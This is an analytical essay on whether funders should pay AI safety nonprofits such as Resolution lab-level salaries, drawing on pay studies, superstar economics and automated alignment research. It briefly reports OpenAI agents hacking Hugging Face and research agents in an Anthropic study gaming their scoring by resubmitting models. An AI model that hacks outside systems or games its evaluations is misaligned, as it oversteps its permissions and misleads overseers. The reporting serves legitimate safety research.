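A researcher who leaves a lab loses early access to its newest models and the computing power to train and alter them. Resolution's founders conceded that joining a lab would have solved their problems with model access and security and let them see how labs train their models. They also expect that labs may refuse to share some models with independent groups that haven't invested heavily in security. Even if a grant paid for security and computing power, a lab could still withhold its models.

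How much this matters depends on the research. Resolution does a lot of mathematical theory, and its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* rules out large training runs. A theorist would give up fairly little by working there. Someone who studies how training changes the behaviour of the largest models might be unable to do the job outside a lab, whatever the salary.

Colleagues also affect whether researchers leave. Resolution's founders believe science moves fastest when very talented people work in the same building and talk regularly. Labs already have many such people, so a nonprofit may find it easier to recruit several friends together than one person alone.

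Nonprofits can compete better on freedom to publish and speak than on pay. Resolution publishes openly by default, after checking for dangerous uses. Its founders also wanted to be able to raise the alarm if they found only obstacles to alignment, and they thought this would be easier from outside a lab.

Beliefs about AI may be the hardest thing to change with money. Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, he said he was less confident than many people at labs that models trained to behave well would still do so once superintelligent. He and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, already disagreed about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019.

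Irving suspects that such disagreements have an "evaporative cooling effect", in which doubters leave the labs and those who remain are more optimistic on average. If he is right, many of the researchers a funder would still have to recruit have considered the case for leaving and rejected it. Some lab safety staff also stay because they think they can do more good there. Resolution itself accepts that people with close access to frontier models are best placed to solve some problems.

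### How much pay would be enough?

People with the same job can need very different salary offers to leave it. Suppose a lab pays $5 million a year for a job, with $1 million in salary and $4 million in shares. An early employee in that job already has $60 million. A recent recruit has $2 million, and none of the $16 million in shares that the lab promised over four years has vested.

Suppose also that both think safety work at a charity is more important, and would accept being 15% poorer after four years in order to do it. The table shows the least the charity would have to pay each of them, ignoring taxes and living costs. The last column shows what the recent recruit would need if the lab's share price had tripled, which would make the unvested shares worth $48 million.

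| | Early employee | Recent recruit | Recent recruit, shares tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns now | $60 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Would receive from the lab over four years | $20 million | $20 million | $52 million |
| Wealth after four years at the lab | $80 million | $22 million | $54 million |
| Wealth they would accept at the charity (15% less) | $68 million | $18.7 million | $45.9 million |
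| Lowest acceptable pay per year | $2 million | $4.2 million | $11 million |

The early employee would leave for 40% of the lab's usual pay for the job. The recent recruit would want 84%, or more than double the usual pay if the shares had tripled. A charity that offered the market rate would overpay the early employee and fail to hire a recruit whose shares had tripled.

Small changes in motivation also greatly change the pay the early employee would accept. If they were willing to be 25% poorer, they would work for nothing. But if they preferred the lab's work and wanted to be 15% richer to leave it, they would need $8 million a year, well above the market rate. With someone this wealthy, a funder should worry less about matching the lab's pay and more about whether the person wants the job.

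The example assumes that people care about percentage changes in their wealth, so a million dollars matters less to someone who has more. This is a standard assumption in economics, though some rich people keep working hard for more money. The $11 million may also be too high, because a cautious recruit would accept less in cash than in shares.

More lab employees are moving into the early employee's position. Anthropic's listing created hundreds of millionaires (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*), and many of them will be able to sell most of their shares in 2027. A charity might then be able to hire some of them for much less than it would cost now.

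### Offers that researchers refused and accepted

Andrew Tulloch reportedly refused Meta's disputed $1.5 billion offer, then joined the company a few months later. When he refused, Meta had not hired anyone from his startup, Thinking Machines Lab, according to Startup Daily's *Expat Australian AI founder turns down Zuck’s $1.5 billion offer*.

A spokesperson for the startup said Andrew Tulloch eventually moved to Meta for "personal reasons", Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. He resigned from Meta in September 2026, less than a year after joining. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he delayed his departure until the company launched its new Muse models and assistant.

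It is hard to tell from this how much pay mattered to Tulloch. When he first refused, he had a stake in a startup that he might have expected to become very valuable, so he wasn't necessarily choosing principle over money. Meta never disclosed what it eventually paid him (杨, 2026, *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职*), and the terms could have been better or worse than the first offer. He had also worked at Meta for 11 years before 2023, so he may simply have liked the job.

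His resignation is more informative for a funder because it shows a very large package doesn't guarantee several years of work. CTech's *Meta loses its $1.5 billion AI recruit* reports that he gave no reason for leaving. If his pay was spread evenly over six years, as the first offer might have been, he left with about 15% of it.

Anthropic's staff provide better evidence that researchers turn down money. Amodei said in 2025 that Meta, despite trying, had hired far fewer people from Anthropic than from other companies, and that some of his employees "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". According to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million* (Burleigh, 2025), Anthropic assigns every recruit a non-negotiable level and responded to Meta's offers by refusing to make exceptions for the people Meta wanted.

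Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. These figures fit Amodei's view that a shared mission keeps people, but they include many staff who never had an offer from Meta, and DeepMind did almost as well. The size of the offers that Anthropic's staff refused is also uncertain, since Burleigh writes of $100 million and Eastern Eye of tens of millions.

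Anthropic employees also had a financial reason to stay, and some of those who turned Meta down probably ended up richer than if they had accepted. Burleigh gives the company's valuation as $61.5 billion, and at its listing price in November 2026 it was worth about $1.1 trillion. An employee's $10 million in shares at the earlier valuation could have grown to as much as $180 million, although new shares issued in between would have reduced this.

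The closest precedent for a charity is OpenAI in its nonprofit days. Ilya Sutskever, whom it paid more than $1.9 million in 2016, told the New York Times in 2018 that he had turned down offers worth multiple times as much. This suggests that a charity can attract an elite researcher with high pay that is still far below the market. But OpenAI also offered Sutskever the chance to build advanced AI, and a safety nonprofit would have to attract researchers like him with different work.

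Researchers who are tired of their lab can also start their own companies. CTech reports that Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and three other senior researchers recently left to launch startups. A startup offers independence and equity, so a charity has to compete with both that option and the lab's counter-offer.

Some hires fail for reasons unrelated to pay. In June 2026 Meta recruited a team from Virtue AI, a startup that makes security tools for AI systems, and let the team go four months later. A Meta spokesman blamed "clashing work styles", according to Asianet Newsable's *META Parts Ways With Virtue AI Hires*. A funder that promised several years of pay to a team like this would want to be able to end the arrangement early.

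### Studies of pay and motivation

Economists have measured how much pay scientists will give up for freedom. In a 2004 study, Scott Stern compared the job offers that each of a group of postdoctoral biologists had received, including the ones they declined. He found that jobs which allowed scientists to publish paid about 25% less than other offers to the same person. Comparing different people would have been misleading, because the best scientists tend to get offers with both more money and more freedom.

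*Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) estimates the pay cut researchers would accept at roughly 20% and argues that universities should compete with AI companies on intellectual freedom and public purpose instead of money. Even with a cut of that size, a researcher who earned $1 million at a lab would want $750,000 to $800,000, much more than the $451,000 that Resolution pays at level 5. A researcher who earned $5 million would want about $4 million.

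Wealthy AI researchers might give up a larger share of their pay than young biologists, since they need the money less. But labs let many of their safety researchers publish, so moving to a charity may not give them much more freedom.

The discount also varies widely from person to person. *The Price of Silence* surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists about industry jobs that allowed or restricted publishing. Some would give up publishing for no extra pay. More able and better-trained scientists wanted more money to give it up, which is encouraging for nonprofits that let people publish freely. But survey respondents may choose differently when real money is at stake.

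Three field experiments tested whether better rewards attract less motivated people. Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi (2013) worked with a Mexican government programme hiring community development agents for poor areas. The programme advertised 5,000 pesos a month at randomly chosen recruitment sites and 3,750 at the others. The higher wage attracted applicants who scored better on an IQ test, had earned more in previous jobs and were at least as interested in public service. It also raised the acceptance rate for job offers by about 15 percentage points, or roughly a third.

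A less encouraging result comes from Uganda, where a charity was recruiting for the new job of village health promoter. Erika Deserranno (2019) varied how much the adverts suggested people could earn. Adverts with higher earnings attracted more applicants, but they made the job seem less beneficial to the community and put off the people who cared most about helping others. Those people tended to stay longer and perform better once hired.

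Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera, Edward Davenport and Scott Lee (2020) studied a national recruitment drive for health workers in Zambia. Some posters emphasised career prospects and others emphasised service to the community, while the pay was the same. The career posters attracted applicants who were less concerned with helping others on average, but this was true only among the less talented. The programme hired the more talented applicants, who were just as public-spirited. Those recruited through the career posters made 29% more home visits, and child malnutrition in their areas fell by 25%.

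The results from Uganda and Zambia probably differ partly because one employer was better able to choose among its applicants. An elite safety programme would hire only a few top researchers and could turn down talented applicants who seemed uninterested in safety, so the Zambian result is somewhat more relevant. The Ugandan result would matter more for a new nonprofit that researchers knew little about, because they might take a huge salary as a sign that it was just another AI company.

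These experiments provide little evidence about how many elite researchers would move. An extra 1,250 pesos a month was a large part of a Mexican applicant's income, but a third more salary might mean almost nothing to someone with $60 million. Lab employees who leave also risk losing unvested equity, which the applicants didn't have. Funders can still learn from the experiments that good pay needn't drive away motivated people as long as the employer selects carefully.

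### Where Resolution's staff came from

Resolution pays very well for a nonprofit, but none of its seven founders came directly from a frontier lab. Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from the UK's AI Security Institute. Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus. More researchers from both organisations joined them.

High pay probably had little influence on the founders' decision. They announced the organisation before Coefficient Giving's grant, when they still had to raise the money for their own salaries. Murfet had already given up a tenured university post to work on alignment, and Irving had left DeepMind for the government. Their careers suggest that some researchers will leave secure or lucrative jobs for work they care about, though perhaps not many.

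Resolution has since hired Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni as a team to work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how minds reason and pursue goals. They plan to continue a line of research from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant used to work.

In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen gives the chance to speed up their research with AI as one reason for joining, and is enthusiastic about colleagues who love theory. The announcement doesn't mention pay, but people rarely give money as a public reason for taking a job. Gillen also thinks that delaying or stopping the race to superintelligence is generally more important than technical safety research. Someone with that view would be unlikely to take a job at a frontier lab, so Resolution's pay probably isn't why Gillen didn't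 join one.

Nearly all of these twelve people had already worked on safety. Resolution's founders warned that they might worsen the shortage of experienced researchers elsewhere by trying to recruit the same people. They also don't plan to hire researchers who still need a lot of mentorship, so at first they will add few newcomers to the field. When a grantee hires from another safety organisation, the field gains a researcher only if that organisation can find a replacement.

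It is too early to say that Resolution's pay has failed to attract people from labs. Labs offer relatively few jobs to theorists, and the organisation is still hiring quickly. Engineers will be a better test, because labs pay them so much and Resolution needs many of them to automate its research. If few of the engineers it hires in its first year come from labs, funders should doubt that salaries of $450,000 to $930,000 are enough to attract them.

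### Would a charity want people who come for the money?

Pay can be the deciding obstacle even for a strongly motivated researcher. The recent recruit in the example would accept being 15% poorer to do safety work. At Resolution's level 5 salary, they would have $3.8 million after four years instead of $22 million, which is 83% less. They might reasonably refuse, especially if they have children or a mortgage in San Francisco, and a funder would be wrong to take this as a lack of commitment.

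Amodei's argument against Meta's hiring supports the opposite view. He said that Meta was "trying to buy something that cannot be bought", meaning belief in a company's mission, and doubted that it was getting the most enthusiastic people. The problem could be worse for safety research. Outsiders have difficulty judging its quality, so a funder depends on researchers who want to find real problems even when the results are disappointing. Someone who came only for the money might choose work that looks impressive, and might return to a lab when the contract ended.

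Amodei was criticising special deals for individuals, though, not high pay in general. Anthropic pays its staff very well and also tries to select for motivation. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews*, it asks job candidates a blunt question about money. Fore adds that Amodei wants new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down. Candidates can easily guess the right answer to a question about their motives, but Anthropic's approach shows that an employer can pay well and still care about why people apply.

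If a charity instead used low pay to test commitment, the test would work poorly among lab researchers because it would partly measure their wealth. In the example, the early employee and the recent recruit care equally about safety, but of the two, only the early employee would accept a salary of $2 million. Wealthy people who were just bored with their old jobs would accept it too.

A researcher's past actions are probably a better guide. A lab researcher who has spent evenings on safety projects, or argued for safety even when it hurt their career, has shown an interest that doesn't depend on the offer. It seems reasonable to pay such a person whatever removes the financial obstacle, within the funder's limits. For a capabilities researcher with no such history, a short paid project would be sensible before anyone discussed $5 million a year.

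A grantee can learn a lot by asking candidates what would persuade them to accept an offer. Some will name a salary, and a funder can decide whether to pay it. Others will ask for model access or to bring three colleagues, and raising their salary offer from $2 million to $5 million probably won't change their minds.

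## What would safety research gain if they came?

Frontier labs pay a few researchers dozens of times as much as their colleagues, but that is weak evidence of how much those people would add to safety research. The gain depends on what they would do at a charity, what they would have done otherwise, and whether the charity can give them the computing power, model access and colleagues they need.

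### Why a small edge can cost so much

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how small differences in ability can produce very large differences in pay. This superstar effect requires that one person's work reach a large market and that quantity be a poor replacement for quality. The Minneapolis Fed illustrates Rosen's argument with music, where several mediocre singers can't make up for one great one.

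The value of hiring a better candidate depends heavily on the size of the market. The economist Robert Frank imagines a company with $10 billion in annual earnings choosing between two finalists for chief executive. If the better one would raise earnings by 3%, that person is worth an extra $300 million a year, so even $100 million in pay would be a bargain. At a company that earned $10 million, the same 3% increase would be worth $300,000.

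AI labs meet both conditions, according to Epoch AI. ChatGPT has almost a billion users, so a small improvement to its underlying model reaches all of them. Labs also have too little computing power to test every idea, which makes it hard to replace one excellent researcher with several good ones.

Epoch AI illustrates this with a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets useful insights from three of them, and a very good researcher gets useful insights from two. Hiring more very good researchers barely helps, because they get the same two insights.

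Suppose each insight is worth $50 million to the lab, and a very good researcher costs $1 million. The lab could pay the superstar up to $51 million and be no worse off, which is 51 times the pay for three insights instead of two. But if the lab could run five more experiments for $10 million, a very good researcher would probably find the third insight that way, and the lab would have no reason to pay a superstar $50 million extra. The premium therefore depends on computing power being scarce.

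### Price and social value

Pay that is 100 times higher doesn't show that someone's research is 100 times better. The economist David Autor (2026) notes in lecture slides on superstars that earnings can be far more unequal than the abilities behind them. Epoch AI draws the same conclusion for AI, and adds that labs may misjudge how much researcher quality matters.

Labs are also paying partly for things a charity doesn't need. Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run, so a lab that hires one may avoid some costly mistakes. A charity that doesn't train frontier models has little use for this knowledge. Labs are in a commercial race too, where a slight lead over a rival can be worth a fortune to the winner but very little to anyone else. Epoch AI compares this to high-frequency traders spending huge sums to trade slightly faster.

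The market price could also be too low, since a lab has no reason to pay for benefits it can't capture. If a safety method prevented a serious accident, people around the world would benefit without paying the researcher anything. A funder therefore has to estimate the value of the research directly rather than infer it from Meta's offers.

### Is good judgement just as scarce in safety research?

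Safety research may have superstars too. Resolution argues that research takes judgement about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, and that people acquire this judgement through long experience and intensive mentorship. It also says that Geoffrey Irving, one of its founders, played an important early role in establishing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers and is now the main alignment technique. If a few people's choice of problem can shape a field for years, one good hire could be very valuable.

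Resolution has an interest in praising its founder, and other people might have developed the technique slightly later. But the example makes it plausible that one person's safety research can reach a very large number of AI systems. It is less clear that such work requires elite researchers rather than a larger number of less accomplished ones.

Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty's model of research, which Epoch AI cites, assumes that researchers search for ideas independently and that the rate of new discoveries falls as fewer ideas remain. If one researcher would find half of the available ideas in a year, a second equally good one would also find half, but half of those would be duplicates, so the second would add only a quarter of the total. A third would add an eighth. This favours hiring someone who can find ideas that others miss, or starting work in a neglected area, over adding another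 talented person to a crowded one.

Anthropic's earlier work on automated research gives some reason to prefer more researchers over a few elite ones. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote that alignment had far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. They also asked whether research needs good taste or just enough variety. If variety is enough, ten capable people working on ten different problems could achieve more than one superstar.

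Judgement from capabilities work may not transfer well, either. Capabilities researchers can usually train a model, test it and learn quickly whether an idea worked. Nobody can safely deploy a very powerful model and wait to see whether it causes a disaster. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment researchers have to rely on indirect measures and judge how much those measures prove. Years of success with fast feedback are limited evidence that someone can do this.

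For the same reason, someone with enough influence to redirect a field could send it the wrong way. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of 19th-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether until experiments and Einstein's theory forced them to abandon the idea. A funder could reduce this risk by backing several research leaders who disagree with each other.

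### The counterfactual calculation

The gain from a hire is the difference between two things:

Gain = value of the new work − value of the old work

The work a researcher leaves behind should count only to the extent that the previous employer can't replace it. One unit in the table is what a typical researcher at a safety nonprofit achieves in a year, and work that makes AI more dangerous has a negative value. The numbers are invented to show where the net effect can change sign.

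| Researcher | Case | New work | Old work lost, after replacement | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab capabilities researcher | Favourable | 4 | −1 | 5 |
| Lab capabilities researcher | Unfavourable | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Lab safety researcher | Favourable | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Lab safety researcher | Unfavourable | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Academic | Favourable | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Academic | Unfavourable | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

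In the favourable case, the capabilities researcher had been doing three units of harm a year by bringing dangerous models closer. Their replacement is slightly less good at the job and does two, so the move prevents only one unit of harm. The other four units of the gain come from the researcher's new safety work. Paying people just to stop working at a lab would therefore achieve little, and even that benefit could disappear if the lab spent the money it saved on more researchers.

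In the unfavourable case, the researcher turns out to be mediocre at alignment. At the lab, they had persuaded colleagues to fix safety problems, and their replacement doesn't. Someone who thinks that faster AI progress is good, or that this lab should stay ahead of less careful ones, would also value the old job more and so see less gain from the move.

Hiring a safety researcher away from an AI lab helps safety research if the lab can find a good replacement and the researcher can pursue a promising idea that the lab neglected. It does harm if the researcher loses access to the models they need and leaves a job that few others could do. If the lab hires the replacement from a safety nonprofit, the nonprofit's loss should count too.

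Safety research loses nothing when an academic leaves an unrelated subject to join it. But an academic who already studies alignment may train students who later join the field, and the university might leave the post empty. The move could then be a net loss for safety research, even though the academic becomes more productive.

The academic may be the best value of the three, because a charity doesn't have to outbid a lab. If a year's work cost $500,000 for the academic and $5 million for the capabilities researcher, then in the favourable cases each million dollars would buy six units of gain from the academic and one from the capabilities researcher. This comparison leaves out what else the money could have paid for.

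A funder can't measure any of these values precisely, but it can ask who would take over the candidate's current project and whether the lab has already turned down the work they want to do. A vague answer to either question would be a reason to assume a smaller gain.

### What the researcher would need outside a lab

An elite researcher's advantage shrinks without enough computing power. In Epoch AI's example, a superstar who can run ten experiments gets one more insight than a very good colleague. At a charity that could run only one experiment in the same time, the expected advantage would be a tenth of an insight.

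Resolution seems to expect high computing costs. It is preparing to raise at least ten times its initial target if its early research goes well, because automated research uses so much computing. Many experiments on small models are cheap, though, so a researcher who mainly works with those would spend far less on computing.

Access to large models can be harder to buy. Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods that AI agents had found on small models on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they didn't adapt the method well enough. An outsider couldn't have run this test and might have spent a year refining a method that doesn't improve the models people use.

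Resolution points out that a lab may not always be free to share its newest models, because others may have a say in who gets access. A funder should therefore settle access before offering a high salary to someone whose research depends on those models. The researcher would also need engineers and colleagues, which an established organisation can provide more easily than a new one.

### What independence adds

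Independent researchers can pursue ideas that labs neglect. Resolution believes that most safety research at labs has narrowed to too few approaches, and that urgent work tends to draw people away from everything else. This is partly why the same person might contribute more outside a lab, even with less computing power.

Outsiders can also check what labs claim. In July and August 2026, three researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* calls their published account the most comprehensive yet. They took no payment from OpenAI, but the company set the terms and limited the scope. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also acknowledges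 that wanting to keep labs cooperative affected some drafting decisions.

Higher salaries wouldn't have given the investigators more time or a wider scope. For this kind of work, a funder may gain more by helping to secure access than by hiring a more famous researcher.

### Anthropic's study of automated researchers

AI agents can already do some alignment research, which affects how much a human researcher is worth. In August 2026 Anthropic released *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which tested whether agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 could correct ten known problems in small, openly available models. The problems included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful).

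Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read past research and the other agents' results, chose a method and wrote a short paper about it before testing it. Another AI model checked the code against the rules, which forbade using benchmark data or copying behaviour from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result.

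The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closed:

Share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

For example, a method that raised a model's score from 40% to 70% closed half the gap to 100%. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and a method that made no progress on any one of them scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

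The agents improved the models on all ten problems. According to Anthropic's summary, they closed 26% to 96% of the gap. The best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the originals in almost every case.

Twenty-eight human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. At the study's rate of $4 an hour per agent, five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960 in model use, while one person's eight hours cost up to $1,200.

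This wasn't a fair contest, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans submitted an idea and couldn't improve it after seeing the results, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of so many noisy scores exaggerates how good the method is.

The agents' advantage also depends on which human proposals they are compared with. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20%. But Anthropic reports that Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. One person's idea was evidently far better than most of the others, which is mild evidence that individual researchers differ a great deal, though that person may have been lucky.

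Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. In Wen and colleagues' earlier study, however, agents that were assigned different directions improved faster and achieved better final results. Neither experiment tested whether people are better than agents at choosing the problem, because the researchers had already chosen it.

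In another test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet's version closed 65% of the gap after about 60 hours, while the version Anthropic released closed 72%. But the score came from the same kind of simulated conversations that Sonnet was optimising for, and the test covered only the ten known problems.

The study has other limits. Its benchmarks imperfectly measure how models behave in real use, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. Some methods may have damaged abilities that nobody measured. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a luckier score. The human group may not have included the strongest alignment researchers, so the study can't show that agents would beat the people a funder might pay millions to hire.

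### Does automation make good judgement more valuable?

Automation probably lowers the value of designing experiments for a well-defined problem, which is the skill in Epoch AI's example. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight AI research tasks. Both proposed experiments, and a separate AI agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, could match the best expert's result with less than half the computing time, at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. The uncertainty is large, but the models have improved quickly since December 2025.

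If such agents became widely available, quantity could replace quality for this skill, and the superstar premium for it should fall. A funder that signs a four-year contract now might then be paying a very high price for a skill that is cheap by the third year.

However, the tasks had clear scores, which most alignment problems lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the models' efficiency fell by about half, although the sample was too small to be sure. None of the models' ideas had a component new to the literature, but neither did the human experts' official submissions, so this alone doesn't show that people still have an advantage.

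There is better evidence that choosing research questions remains difficult for AI. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent language technology papers and asked them to propose and rank small follow-up experiments. AI judges rated 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new, but only about 5% opened a new direction. The experiments the models ranked first were not measurably better than the ones they wrote first.

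People who are good at choosing research questions could become more valuable as AI agents take over the rest of the work. At $4 an hour each, 100 agents running all year would cost about $3.5 million, not counting the computing power for their experiments. If better direction made the agents' work 20% more valuable, and that work was worth what it cost, the improvement would be worth $700,000 a year. With 1,000 agents, it would be worth $7 million a year.

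Even experienced researchers may direct this work badly, though. Bowkis and colleagues say that people's judgement is systematically flawed when they steer a body of research and combine its evidence. They conclude that developers must train agents to do these tasks reliably, but report minimal progress so far. In the early stages of automation that they describe, people still make most of these decisions. Resolution, which two of the paper's four authors helped to found, plans to organise its automated research around human judgement in the meantime. People also decided what to measure in Anthropic's study, and Wen and colleagues expect designing good evaluations to become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

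Funders should therefore be careful about which skills they pay for. Researchers who excel at making models score higher may soon be competing with cheap agents, while those who can recognise a new danger and find a way to measure it could give those agents useful work. Before offering several million dollars a year, a funder could pay a candidate to design a test for an alignment failure that has no benchmark yet.

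## Would a few very high salaries distort pay at nonprofits?

A researcher whose work is worth $5 million a year could still be a poor hire if the salary pushes up costs elsewhere. Colleagues may ask for more money, and other nonprofits may then have to match their pay. Policy and operations staff may leave for better-paid research, and donors or the public may lose trust in the charity. Raises for colleagues are the easiest of these effects to calculate, and they could raise the cost of the hire by more than half. Direct evidence from AI safety organisations is scarce, so most of what follows relies on worked examples and studies of other workplaces.

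### Colleagues who ask for more

Suppose a nonprofit has 40 staff who earn $250,000 on average, a payroll of $10 million a year. It hires one researcher at $5 million, and the other 40 then receive raises of 30%. The raises cost $3 million a year, so the hire costs $8 million, not $5 million. In general:

Full yearly cost = new salary + (average raise × existing payroll)

The tax on charity pay above $1 million would bring the total to $8.84 million. The table leaves out that tax and shows how the cost of the same $5 million hire depends on the organisation's size.

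| Existing staff | Payroll before the hire | Cost with 10% raises | Cost with 30% raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2.5 million | $5.25 million | $5.75 million |
| 40 | $10 million | $6 million | $8 million |
| 100 | $25 million | $7.5 million | $12.5 million |

A small organisation has fewer other staff to give raises to, but it may lack the engineers and computing power that an elite researcher needs.

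Raises can also outlast the researcher whose salary prompted them. If the researcher left after a year, as Andrew Tulloch left Meta, the charity could hardly cut everyone else's pay. Over four years, it would have spent $5 million on the researcher and $12 million on the raises.

The 30% raise is only an assumption, and a charity can refuse to give it. But refusing would be harder after the hire, because staff would no longer believe a director who said there was no money for raises. Staff with offers from labs would be in the best position to insist, and the charity might give raises only to them. If ten of the 40 staff were researchers who earned $400,000 each, raising their pay by 30% would cost $1.2 million, bringing the total cost of the hire to $6.2 million.

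Some nonprofits avoid these arguments by paying everyone about the same. AIM, a charity incubator formerly called Charity Entrepreneurship, credits its flat pay with limiting internal politics over pay. AIM doesn't work on AI safety, and it recently widened its pay range for reasons that are also relevant to AI safety nonprofits.

### What happened when people learned their colleagues' pay

In 2008 the Sacramento Bee put the salaries of California state employees, including those at the University of California, into a searchable online database. For *Inequality at Work* (2011), Card, Mas and two other economists emailed randomly chosen employees on three of the university's campuses to tell them about the site. Three to ten days later, they surveyed all employees on those campuses about their pay, their job satisfaction and whether they planned to look for other work.

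The email raised the share of people who had used the site from 19% to almost 50%. Among employees who earned less than the median for their department and type of job, it lowered an index of satisfaction by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The share who were very likely to look for a new job rose by 4.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. The effect came mostly from the lowest-paid quarter of each department. The email did not make employees who earned more than the median any more satisfied.

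Card and colleagues' results suggest that the lower-paid employees took the news badly. The researchers also considered the possibility that these employees would take it well, since a highly paid colleague may be a sign of what they could earn later.

Among the 20 people in the lower half of the example nonprofit's pay range, an increase of 4.3 percentage points would mean about one more person seriously looking for a new job. The true effect of knowing colleagues' pay was probably larger, because the email prompted only 28% of its recipients to use the site. If the whole effect came from that 28%, it was about 15 percentage points, or three people out of 20. Even if all three left and replacing each cost a full year's average salary, the one-time cost would be $750,000, compared with $3 million a year for a general raise, so on these numbers the nonprofit should refuse the raise.

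That calculation may be too optimistic, because few of the university's employees can have had a close colleague who earned 20 times as much. The 6,411 people in the main analysis earned about $67,000 on average, and only about a fifth of employees answered the survey.

On the other hand, employees' pay rank within their department mattered more than the size of the pay gap, and one new top earner moves everyone else down only one place. Employees also cared most about the people around them. At the Los Angeles campus, 87% of people who used the site because of the email looked up colleagues in their own department, while only about a quarter looked up high-profile employees. So an operations manager might mind a famous researcher earning $5 million less than they would mind a fellow manager earning $30,000 more than them.

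### When colleagues can't see the difference

Resentment can also make people work less. *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality* (Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani, 2018) describes a month-long experiment with full-time manufacturing workers in India. Each team of three made a product that nobody else in the factory made, such as rope or brooms, so teammates were the obvious people to compare wages with. Breza explains in a research note that teammates sat together but worked individually.

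In some teams, chosen at random, everyone earned the same daily wage. In others, wages depended on how productive each worker had been before the experiment. Where workers could not easily see how much their teammates produced, unequal pay reduced output by 0.45 standard deviations and attendance by 18 percentage points. Some workers apparently chose to lose a day's wage rather than come in. Workers in teams with unequal pay also became worse at cooperating, even when cooperation was in their own interest.

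But when workers could clearly see that their higher-paid teammates were more productive, unequal pay had no discernible effect on output, attendance or how well the group got along. These workers seemed to object to unequal pay only when they couldn't see a reason for it.

Researchers' contributions are hard to compare. An alignment researcher may work on a theory for two years before anyone knows whether it is right. Even then, the result is an unreliable measure of ability, because a sensible idea can fail and a weak researcher can get lucky. Most papers have several authors, and readers can't tell who had the key idea. If safety research prevents an accident, it is hard to prove that the accident would otherwise have happened.

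Close colleagues have some idea of who is best, because they argue with each other and read each other's drafts. An elite researcher's earlier work is also often public. A team of theorists might readily accept a very high salary for someone whose theorems they already use. They have less reason to accept it for someone known for improving a lab's products, since that record doesn't show unusual ability in alignment. In either case, operations staff would have to rely on the researchers' judgment.

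A charity could therefore have the team work with a candidate for a few weeks and ask for their opinion before making an offer. If the team doubts that the candidate is exceptional, the charity should expect resentment over the salary as well as disappointing research. If that resentment made the 40 colleagues 10% less productive, the charity would lose work worth about $1 million a year, even if it gave no raises.

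### When other nonprofits have to match

Other nonprofits may have to match the raises that follow a $5 million salary, but not the salary itself, because very few of their staff could get that job. In the example, average pay for the original staff rises from $250,000 to $325,000, so any organisation that recruits the same kinds of people now faces a competitor that pays more.

Suppose ten other nonprofits of the same size have a combined payroll of $100 million. Raising pay by an average of 5% would cost them $5 million a year, as much as the elite researcher's salary. The hire would then cost $13 million in total, of which the nonprofit that made it would pay only $8 million. A small funder might ignore the other $5 million, but Coefficient Giving funds so many safety organisations that it would pay a good part of it.

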